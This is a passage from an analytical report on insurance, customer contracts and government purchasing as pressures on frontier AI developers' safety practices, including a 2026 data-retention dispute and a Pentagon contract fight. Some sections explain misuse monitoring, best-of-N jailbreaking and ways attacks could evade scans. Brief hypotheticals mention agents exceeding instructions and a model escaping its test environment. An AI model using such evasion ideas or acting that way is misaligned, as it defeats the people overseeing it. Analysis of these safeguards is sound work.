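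The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further than ISO. Its "absolute" exclusion removes cover for any claim arising out of "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to an article on healthcare in the National Law Review. Leung and colleagues list the exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. CSIS objects to the word "alleged", because someone suing a company could deprive it of cover merely by mentioning AI in the complaint. The broad wording may also hurt Berkley, because courts generally read ambiguous terms against the insurer, and a policyholder could argue that a definition of AI that covers predictive text is ambiguous. Courts have yet to test the blanket exclusions, according to another article in the National Law Review.

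Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has tried to stop insurers from excluding AI. Nick Studer, who leads its broking business, wrote to leading insurers in 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would cause more disputes. He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer insisted on an exclusion. Marsh has bargaining power because it negotiates for many policyholders, but its aim is to keep businesses covered. As Hindustan Times reports the letter, Studer did not ask insurers to demand safer AI in return. He accepted that brokers, insurers and clients still have to work out what to do about agents that make decisions by themselves.

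### Firms that use AI and firms that build it

The ISO exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to write up consultations, the system invents a detail, and a patient dies after the wrong treatment. The clinic's malpractice policy would probably pay if a doctor had read the note and missed the mistake. It is less clear whether it would pay if the software had passed the note straight into a prescription. The software supplier's insurance might also pay. The National Law Review presumes that an errors and omissions policy sold to an AI supplier would cover AI errors, since it would otherwise be of little use.

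The clinic's contract may limit what it can recover from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit OpenAI's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other developers offer similar terms. Major developers protect business customers against some intellectual property claims. If the clinic had paid $100,000 over those 12 months and owed the patient's family $3 million, it could recover at most $100,000 under such terms. The limit binds only the customer who agreed to it, so the family might still be able to sue the developer directly.

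A business that loses its insurance may have little power to demand a safer model or a better contract. CSIS reports that even large customers often accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a few companies sell frontier models. The exclusions also give developers little reason to improve. The CG 40 47 exclusion applies to generative AI in general, so more thorough testing by a developer does not restore its customers' cover.

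Developers could also lose cover under their own policies. If an insurer added the CG 40 47 exclusion to a developer's general liability policy, the policy would no longer pay for a lawsuit claiming that a chatbot encouraged a suicide. Berkley's exclusion applies to the "development" of AI as well as its use. An older policy with no AI exclusion may not pay either. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Claims that a chatbot's design harmed its users may lead to similar disputes.

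### What the market covers on paper

Leung and colleagues tried to map which AI risks insurers accept. They checked 55 threats, including invented answers, copyright infringement, deepfake fraud and out-of-control agents, against 26 insurance products or exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using public documents and some help from language models, then discussed their disagreements.

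The paper found no position in 969 combinations, or 68%, often because the product had nothing to do with the threat. Of the other 461, where insurers had taken a position, it coded 243 (53%) as expressly covered, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded.

That 53% probably makes AI sound more insurable than it is. The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, even though the contract might be narrower, and they accept that the result is an upper limit. The choice of products probably raises the figure too, since 14 of the 26 were designed or adapted to cover AI. An analysis published by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, instead compared eight ordinary kinds of corporate insurance with 14 AI risks. CSIS reports that it found cover available in only 13 of the 112 combinations, with limited cover in another nine.

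Neither exercise measures how much an insurer would pay, so a $1 million policy could count the same as a $50 million one. Insurers also may not focus on the most common losses. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change, but Leung and colleagues found no cases of it in a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents. Three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

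The most important result for frontier developers is that no product in the study covered the combined losses that a failure in a widely used model could cause across many insurers' customers. Most of the other threats came from security catalogues of attacks on AI systems in use, so they are more relevant to a bank with a chatbot than to a developer deciding whether to release a new frontier model.

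### How specialist underwriters work

Several companies now sell policies that expressly cover AI. Some, including Armilla, AIUC and Testudo, are managing general agents, which design and sell policies but rely on insurers to fund claims. They differ in what they cover and what they check.

Munich Re has sold its aiSure policy since 2018. The insurer agrees a performance target for a particular AI system, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system misses it. For example, a company selling software that screens mortgage applications might promise lenders that it will make mistakes in no more than 2% of cases. Munich Re would examine the software, set a price and back the promise. If mistakes rose to 5%, it would help the company compensate the lenders. The premium rises with use, and Munich Re limits what it pays on each guarantee. The arrangement gives the seller a reason to keep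 the software accurate, but only for the task and the measure in the contract.

AIUC, co-founded by former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, uses a more general safety test. It insures an AI agent only if the agent meets AIUC-1, the company's own standard for safety and reliability, and outside testers evaluate the agent every quarter. AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, became a policyholder in February 2026. CSIS presents ElevenLabs as voluntarily paying for verification because it leads to insurance.

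Regular testing is better than the questionnaires that cyber insurers relied on, since an agent can change after a company fills in a form. But AIUC has to compete for customers, and if its standard is too lenient, the insurers behind the policies may bear much of the cost of claims.

Armilla sells liability cover of up to $25 million, backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, for problems such as invented answers and poor performance. It also sells warranties that an AI company can offer to its own customers. Testudo started selling policies in January 2026, mainly to medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI. Its policies cover lawsuits. Among established insurers, Beazley asks clients how they manage AI before it covers them, and QBE covers fines under the European Union's AI Act only if the client can show that it follows the Act's governance rules.

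Most of these checks cover a finished product or the company that uses it. A bank could satisfy an insurer by adding a filter to its chatbot or having staff approve large payments. Neither step requires OpenAI or Google to change the underlying model. An underwriter would have more influence on frontier developers if it tested the model itself and charged higher premiums to every business that used a model that did poorly.

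Restricted access also makes frontier models harder for insurers to assess, according to Gallagher Re's June 2026 report. Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to approved organisations because it was very good at finding security flaws, which meant insurers could not examine it properly. Restricting access may make the model safer while making its safety harder to verify. The restriction may not have protected insurers for long. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos in the same hacking tests.

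Governments could help by licensing outside testers. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows the state to license up to five testers from July 2027, and companies that pass their checks can use the result as evidence in court. CSIS wants more licensing of this kind, so that insurers have something reliable to base their prices on. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for CSIS's research. The Connecticut scheme checks particular uses of AI, which is also what most of the specialist policies cover.

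It is unclear whether any frontier developer has changed a safety practice to get insurance. Press accounts of OpenAI's policy discuss its size and name the broker, but give no conditions. ElevenLabs, which is not a frontier developer, accepted tests in return for cover, but its purchase alone does not show that it made its product safer. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic helped write AIUC's report on the insurance market. Their involvement gives underwriters a way to learn from the developers, but it is not evidence that insurers demanded anything or that either developer changed its practices.

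### Directors' and officers' insurance

Insurers could put pressure on executives personally through directors' and officers' insurance, which protects them when someone sues them over how they ran the company. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who sits on a White House AI task force, suggested in 2026 that this insurance could help enforce the voluntary White House accord on AI companies' internal controls. He said that if staff reported a safety problem under the accord, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to refuse cover.

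Suppose an engineer warns the board in writing that a model keeps escaping from its test environment, the board releases it anyway, and shareholders later sue the directors over an accident. If the insurer can refuse to pay because the directors knew about the problem, the directors may have to rely on the company or their own savings for their defense. A director who expects this has a personal reason to delay the release until the problem is fixed.

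But it could also discourage warnings. An executive who fears losing cover may ask staff to raise concerns by telephone, or choose investigators who are unlikely to find much. The insurer's right to refuse payment would depend on the policy's wording and on what the directors told the insurer when they applied. The company could also promise to pay the directors' costs itself, which would remove much of their personal risk. And many of these lawsuits come from shareholders, whose losses may have little to do with the harm to the public.

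The idea is more promising if insurers ask for evidence before selling the policy. They could require the board to record each safety warning and explain its response, and could promise not to refuse cover merely because a warning exists. Executives who received a warning would then risk their cover only if they ignored it.

### Compulsory insurance and punitive damages

Small policies can do little about catastrophic risks, so several researchers want governments to intervene. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for compulsory liability insurance like that required for nuclear power. He argues that insurers would examine developers before covering them, and that this would force developers to spend more on safety.

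In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil also proposes compulsory insurance and a new use for punitive damages. Since a bankrupt developer could not pay for a catastrophe, Weil would have the court award punitive damages after a smaller accident that showed the developer had been running the larger risk.

Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which the developer could never pay for. The expected harm is $100 million. The flaw also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident first. If a court would add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer faces an expected cost of 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, and has a financial reason to spend up to that much on removing the flaw before release.

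Punitive damages of this kind address the judgment-proof problem better than ordinary damages do, but they work only if a smaller accident happens before the catastrophe. Some flaws might cause no serious harm until they caused a catastrophe. The court would also have to estimate the chance of something that had never happened. If it put the chance at 1 in 10,000 when the true figure was 1 in 100,000, it would award $10 billion instead of $1 billion. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would have to change the rules. Even if they did, a developer with $2 billion could not pay a $10 billion award.

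Compulsory insurance could provide the missing money if insurers were prepared to sell it, but according to Lewin-Smith they are not. A law requiring $10 billion of cover would currently stop developers from operating, unless it let them use captives, which would bring back the judgment-proof problem. Developers could easily meet a $50 million requirement, but it would add little incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Legislators could start low and raise the requirement as the market grew. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

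### A government insurer of last resort

Cristian Trout wants developers to share their risks through a mutual. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a more direct role for government, which would require developers to buy its protection against losses that private insurers could not cover. The fee would depend on the risk, so a developer could reduce it by making its models safer.

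No claims record exists for calculating such a fee, so Trout would ask experts, including the developers, to estimate the risks. A scoring method would reward answers that were more common than the other experts had predicted. This is meant to encourage honesty even when nobody can check the answers. The government would spend the fees on safety research, giving more to projects that attracted contributions from several developers.

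The scheme would charge developers before a catastrophe, without requiring private investors to set aside billions of dollars. In the earlier example, the $20 million safeguard would cut the developer's fee from $50 million to $20 million a year, which would make the safeguard worth buying.

However, the fee would be only as accurate as the risk estimate behind it. If half the experts think a catastrophe has a 1% chance and the other half think 0.01%, the fee for a possible $10 billion loss could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. Developers would know more than most of the other experts but would have a reason to underestimate the risk. The scoring method might not prevent this if they agreed on their answers in advance. Politicians could also keep the fee low to help their country's AI companies, in which case the insurance would subsidize risk-taking.

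### The nuclear model

The United States has insured nuclear power in a similar way since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers had been unwilling to cover reactors on their own. Congress has repeatedly renewed the scheme, most recently until 2065. The scheme divides the cost of an accident into layers, and AIUC's report sketches a version for AI.

| Layer | Nuclear power in 2026 | AIUC's sketch for AI |
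|---|---|---|
| Private cover | $500 million for each large power plant site | About $500 million |
| Charge on the whole industry after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in total | A pool in the low tens of billions |
| Government | Congress decides how to compensate victims for anything more | Federal money above the industry's share |

The middle layer is unusual because every reactor's owner must help to pay, in yearly instalments, if an accident at one plant costs more than $500 million. This helps to explain why nuclear operators review one another's safety. It does less to deter the company that causes the accident, which pays the same per reactor as every other owner, about 1% of the total. The Act also limits the industry's liability, so owners have little financial reason to consider harm that costs more than the middle layer covers, and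 much of the pressure to prevent it has to come from government inspectors.

If five frontier AI developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each could owe $4 billion. Each would have a strong reason to check whether its rivals were careful, and to object if they weren't. But if one developer caused a $20 billion loss, the other four would have to pay about $16 billion of it. Some of them might not have the cash, especially if the accident also caused investors and customers to abandon AI companies. The pool would need to charge riskier developers more, or collect some of the money in advance.

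CSIS supports a layered scheme but identifies two further problems with the comparison to nuclear power. The United States has roughly 100 commercial reactors in known places, and one agency oversees them. AI models run inside millions of business processes with no single regulator, so a fault could cause losses scattered across many industries. It would also be harder to decide when the government should pay. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued for years about whether a war exclusion applied to its claim of about $1.4 billion. A law on AI catastrophes would have to specify in advance which failures counted, how large the losses had to be and who would decide.

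Leung and colleagues expect a government scheme to arrive last, if at all. They think businesses are more likely to start by spreading their work across several AI providers, forming mutuals, or buying policies with a special limit for failures at a provider. Investors could also take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which lose value when a defined disaster happens, but there is no agreed measure of AI failure that could trigger these bonds.

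Developers who expect taxpayers to pay for a catastrophe have less reason to prevent one, even in years when nothing happens. CSIS overlooks this when it argues that preparing government support would cost nothing if private insurers could manage alone, because nobody would claim on it. AIUC's report raises a similar concern about the US government's terrorism insurance scheme, which it says works as a subsidy and has encouraged moral hazard. A government that promised to cover AI catastrophes would need to charge for the promise or make it depend on safety checks that developers could fail.

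## Business customers' purchasing terms

Large customers have much more to withhold from a frontier AI developer than insurers, who offer it little cover. Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and they question a supplier in detail before they sign a contract. Most of their questions, however, are about their own data, security and costs.

### From questionnaire to contract

Suppose a bank wants its programmers to use a frontier model. Its security team sends the developer a questionnaire about encryption, staff access to data, past breaches and how soon the developer would report a new one. Since the developer answers these questions itself, the bank also asks for certificates from outside auditors.

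American buyers usually ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines how a supplier protects its systems and its customers' data. Auditors look at the controls at one moment for a Type I report and test them over a period, typically six to twelve months, for a Type II report. According to *Claude Enterprise Security 2026*, a guide on a personal blog, Anthropic's Type II report covers security, availability and confidentiality. To check these, an auditor might test whether people who leave the company lose access to its systems promptly. The auditor does not need to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Security still affects safety somewhat, because someone who stole a model could run it without the developer's safeguards.

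ISO 42001, an international standard from 2023, is closer to safety practice. A company that wants the certificate must have a system for managing AI, with people in charge, written policies, a procedure for assessing risks and regular reviews. An outside certifier checks that the company has the system and follows it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. But the standard sets no pass mark for a model, so a company could follow its own procedure faithfully and still release a dangerous one. (AIUC-1, the insurance standard for AI agents, can also serve as a sales credential.)

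The bank's lawyers then ask whether the developer may train models on the bank's prompts, where it stores them and for how long. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI normally keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse by businesses that build its models into their software for up to 30 days. Subject to OpenAI's approval, a business can get zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer keeps no copy of the customer's prompts or the model's responses. OpenAI also charges 10% more for recent models when a customer wants its data kept in a chosen region. Terms on training and location affect only privacy and price, but a retention term also affects safety because the developer searches the stored prompts for misuse.

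The contract also settles who pays when something goes wrong. Developers usually cap their liability at about a year's fees, and negotiating over that cap is mostly negotiating over price. The same is true of indemnities, in which the developer promises to cover certain claims against the customer, usually over copyright. But some indemnities encourage customers to keep safeguards on. For example, Microsoft's 2023 promise to defend customers of its AI products against copyright claims applies only if they use the products' built-in filters.

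Developers make other safety demands of their customers. OpenAI makes businesses with zero data retention responsible for making sure their users follow its rules. Anthropic suggests that businesses restrict what their users can ask, and offers them free filters for harmful prompts.

Finally, the bank may buy the model from Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of from the developer. It probably already stores data with one of these cloud companies, which can save it some of the work of approving a new supplier. Almost half of Anthropic's sales go through the Amazon and Google marketplaces, so either company could put strong pressure on Anthropic to test its models more thoroughly. But cloud companies also earn money by selling new models quickly.

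### The retention dispute

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, and refused to offer zero data retention for it. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would keep prompts and responses for 30 days for Fable 5, for Mythos 5, the restricted version with fewer safeguards, and for any future models of similar ability. Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. But Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that businesses that had negotiated contracts promising zero data retention could not get it with the new models. They could keep it only with older models.

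Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by examining many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. A filter that examines each request separately and then discards it cannot detect that 200 similar requests came from the same account. Anthropic also wanted to detect spies and extortionists who spread their work over many ordinary-looking tasks.

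The rule let a small group of approved Anthropic reviewers read customers' conversations, including any secrets in them, if software had flagged the conversation for serious harm or the customer had asked for a review. Anthropic logged each review and blocked reviewers from copying the text. It could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

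Microsoft reacted within a day. On 10 June Reuters cited a report in The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Windows Central reports that Microsoft worried about customer data and company secrets reaching a rival if Anthropic's software flagged them. TelecomLive's *Microsoft is not the only company ‘warning’ about using Anthropic Claude Fable* reports that Microsoft removed Fable 5 from the menu its own staff used in its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, but kept offering it to customers.

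Many banks, hospitals and law firms had promised their own clients to control who held their data, so letting Anthropic store it would have meant notifying those clients and rewriting contracts. They also had reason to fear that a court could order Anthropic to keep the data longer. In the copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court had ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a newsletter article, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, refused to run its verified tests of the model to avoid exposing its private questions.

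It is hard to tell how much business Anthropic lost because of the rule, partly because the US government soon interrupted sales. On 12 June Anthropic disabled both models for everyone after an export-control order barred foreign nationals from using them, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July with the retention rule still in force.

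In a risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic described the rule as likely to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and as a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not do the same. The rule was two months old by then, but the passage calls it a recently announced plan, so Anthropic may have written the prediction earlier. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic had also tried to calm customers by not applying the rule to its latest Opus model.

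Competitors did not follow Anthropic in requiring data logs. On 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for misuse across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already testing the system with customers. The next day, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic confirmed that his company was working on something similar with more than 100 customers, according to The Stack.

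By November, OpenAI's documentation allowed it to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model. It could then store that customer's prompts in encrypted form, which human reviewers could not read unless the law required it. If it needed to investigate or prevent severe harm, it could keep prompts that its software had flagged and let staff read them. Both developers therefore wanted to be able to look back at stored prompts, but OpenAI reserved storage for selected customers, whereas Anthropic had required it for everyone.

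Anthropic announced its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use both Fable models with zero data retention. Anthropic began rolling out the system on 23 November, four days after its shares started trading.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

The new system still requires businesses to keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but lets them store these in their own cloud storage. When a bank employee sends Fable a prompt, Anthropic's usual filters check it and the model answers. The prompt and answer then go to the bank's storage account, and temporary copies are soon deleted, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. The bank encrypts the files with its own keys, decides who may open them and logs access.

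Software then searches the files for signs of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen employee logins, and agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, told Bloomberg that the software does "occasional 15-minute scans". Fifteen minutes could be how long each scan lasts or how much activity it covers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions a rolling window of activity without giving its length. The length matters because an attacker who knew it could spread an operation over a longer period.

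If the software finds something suspicious, it creates a report called a Safety Case. The report gives the type of harm and the reference numbers of the conversations, but not their text. The bank's security staff look up the conversations, decide whether the alarm is real and tell Anthropic what they found. Anthropic also gets an alert, but cannot open the conversations.

The table compares the systems, assuming that a customer chooses the most private options in the last two.

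| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Does software look for patterns across them? | Who can read one that is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero data retention | Nobody, unless the customer does | No | Nobody at the developer |
| Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic or a cloud company | Yes | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Yes | The customer's staff |
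| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer | Yes | The customer's staff |

Even under the new system, Anthropic's software has to decrypt the conversations to scan them. A customer that supplies its own key can check some of this, because its cloud provider logs each use of the key, as Anthropic explains in its general guide to such keys. The log can show when the software opened the data, but not whether the software was good at finding attacks. For customers who buy through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards itself and the data stays on its systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). In those cases, Anthropic depends on a company that is both its investor and its competitor to operate one of its safety measures.

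Anthropic does not charge for the system. Customers pay their cloud provider for storage, a cost Turow expects to be immaterial. Businesses without special privacy needs can use the new models under the ordinary 30-day rule.

### Whether customers weakened the safeguard

Customers weakened monitoring for a while. In June, Anthropic presented 30-day storage as necessary for detecting attacks spread over many requests. From September, it allowed some businesses to use the same models with no storage. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of models subject to the retention rule, still showed this option in late November, including for the newly released Fable 5.2. The option covers businesses' internal applications. Anthropic's real-time filters remain on, and it can withdraw the option if someone misuses a model. But while a business uses the option, Anthropic cannot search a month of its prompts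 for an attack spread over many requests.

The final system again searches for patterns, but without an outside reviewer. A bank has a strong interest in finding a thief who is using an employee's login, because the bank is a victim. Its staff also know their systems, so they may recognise a false alarm faster than Anthropic could. The bank has less reason to report an employee who is using the model to attack someone else, especially if the report could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic would see that the software had raised an alarm, but would have to rely largely on the bank's account of what happened.

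Attacks spread over several customers may also be harder to detect. Anthropic argued that it needed to compare activity across accounts as well as over time. If ten companies each keep their own records, encrypted with their own keys, software that scans each company separately could miss an attacker who splits the work among them. Anthropic might be able to connect alerts from different companies, but only if the scans had raised some.

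The argument for the new system is that more businesses will accept it. Suppose 100 companies insist on privacy and each suffers one attack. Under the June rule, 60 give in and use the new model, and Anthropic's monitoring catches 80% of the attacks on them, or 48. The other 40 move to a competitor that does not monitor across requests. Under the new system, all 100 use the model, so Anthropic catches more attacks than before if its monitoring detects more than 48% of them. The new system would compare less favourably if the 40 companies had stayed with an older, less dangerous model.

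Neither developer has published figures that would settle the matter, such as how many staged attacks each system detects. The newsletter article that compared the two designs criticized both companies for not publishing an independent audit. OpenAI has since published a technical paper on its system, but the company's own description of its safeguard cannot replace an outside test.

The evidence that customers caused the change is much better than the evidence about its effect on safety. Customers objected in June, Anthropic changed course in September, and Anthropic attributes the new design to regulated companies that found it hard to use the models. OpenAI's offer in August probably added to the pressure, since it gave unhappy customers an alternative. But it cannot have started Anthropic's work, because Anthropic was already working with more than 100 customers to design a system. Help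 Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, an American group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest banks, had spent months on the system.

These customers succeeded partly because they could see the safeguard. They had to switch on data storage before they could use Fable 5, so Anthropic could not have hidden the rule, and they would soon have noticed if it had broken a promise to drop it. They also wanted the same thing and had a group to negotiate through. People a misused model might harm had no comparable place in the talks. As Help Net Security notes, the 100 or so companies were a self-selected group of large buyers, and the banks among them asked for control over their own records.

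### What buyers have achieved in other industries

Even a powerful buyer can find it hard to improve a supplier's conduct. After campaigners in the 1990s accused Nike of using sweatshops, the company wrote a code of conduct and sent inspectors to its suppliers' factories. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), by Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause, analysed Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries and found that conditions at almost 80% of them stayed the same or got worse over time.

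The audits also missed important differences between factories. Locke and Monica Romis compared two Mexican factories with similar audit scores and found that one paid its workers better and gave them more say in how they worked. Nike's own orders contributed to the violations. When a brand changes an order late and still wants it on time, it encourages the factory to demand overtime, which the brand's inspectors then record as a violation.

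Locke and colleagues found much better results where Nike also helped suppliers to schedule their work and improve quality. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017), a later study by Greg Distelhorst, Jens Hainmueller and Locke, examined Nike's efforts to spread lean manufacturing, which reduces waste and gives workers more responsibility for finding faults. Among more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries, adopting the method was associated with a fall of 15 percentage points in violations of labour standards, mainly on pay and working hours, but the researchers found no effect on health and safety. Factories apparently improved only where better treatment of workers also helped production.

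Companies that buy AI have less leverage over their suppliers than Nike had. Nike could inspect a factory floor, understood how to make shoes and could choose among hundreds of suppliers. A bank cannot watch a developer test a model, would probably not know which tests to ask for, and has only a few developers to choose from. A bank may also make conflicting demands, as Nike did. It might ask for a model that criminals cannot misuse but refuse to let the developer keep the records that would reveal misuse.

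Studies of ISO 14001, a certificate for environmental management, are more encouraging. Like ISO 42001, it requires a company to have policies, targets, reviews and an outside audit, but sets no minimum level of performance. Buyers helped spread it. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to obtain it within a few years. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared about 3,700 American industrial sites and found that certified sites complied better with air-pollution law. Their *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), which covered more than 3,000 sites, found that certified sites also reduced their emissions more.

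Cleaner companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this with statistical methods, but could not assign certificates at random. They also did not separate sites that joined to satisfy a customer from those that joined for other reasons, and a company that wants only to keep a contract might do the least the auditor will accept.

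The certified sites also had to obey the Clean Air Act, which set definite limits and let regulators fine sites that broke them. A management system can help a company meet such limits. AI developers face far fewer of them and mostly write their own, so an ISO 42001 certificate may confirm only that a developer followed the rules it chose. Buyers could make the certificate more useful by asking to see the risk assessments behind it.

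### Whether businesses ask for safety tests

There is little public evidence that businesses ask frontier developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. The banks' work with Anthropic shows unusually clearly what large buyers want. Scott DePasquale, who runs their group, said its members had defined who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. All four points concern the banks' own information. Customers such as Stripe, Snowflake and Wells Fargo also praised the result mainly for keeping data under their control. But Anthropic chose which comments to publish, and companies usually keep their contracts secret, so some buyers may have asked for more.

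A business could make a stronger demand without running any tests itself. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research group METR among the outside organisations that have tested its models. A bank's contract could say that its staff will not use a new model until one of these bodies has examined it and the bank has seen a summary. The bank could easily check this, and the main drawback would be waiting for the model while competitors used it.

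The bank would also get little of the benefit, since the harm from misuse would often fall on strangers. It can protect itself more cheaply by limiting what the model can do on the bank's network. This may explain why the best-known case of businesses turning down a frontier model was over privacy. There seems to be no documented case of a large customer leaving a frontier developer because the developer tested its models too little, at least outside military contracts, where the dispute has been over which uses a developer may forbid.

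## Governments as customers

For much of 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. A bank that dislikes a supplier's terms can negotiate or buy elsewhere. A government can also set the same terms for all its agencies, so that a supplier who refuses them loses every agency at once. It can formally bar a supplier, and it can pressure the supplier's other customers because many of them also sell to the government. It has legal powers that private buyers lack, such as the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the US government compel American companies to supply what national defence needs.

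A government should also care more than a bank about harm to strangers, because it is responsible for public safety. In principle, this makes a government the customer most likely to demand safer models, but the Pentagon's best-documented demand was for fewer restrictions.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

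The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with weaker outside checks than the commercial product. Anthropic's software can detect harmful use of commercial Claude as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, it only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. Claude Gov's usage policy was also looser, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without human involvement. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see how the military used the model, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

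In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. This is unusually clear evidence of a customer's influence, because the concession followed a dated demand and nothing else seems to explain it.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to control weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records of where people's phones have been. A team of analysts could use them to study a few hundred people, but a model could profile almost everyone.

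On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would have broken the department's own rule. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Lin noted that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

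### The order to federal agencies

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude even to answer customers' emails.

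Civilian agencies, none of which had been negotiating over autonomous weapons, acted within days. The Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services, among others, cut off access to Anthropic's products, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company and remove it as a subcontractor.

On 4 March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it had designated the company a supply chain risk. It relied on two laws, which led to two court cases. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, justified the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and had become increasingly hostile in the press. That same morning he sent Amodei new contract language and said that they were "very close".

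### Two courts, two answers

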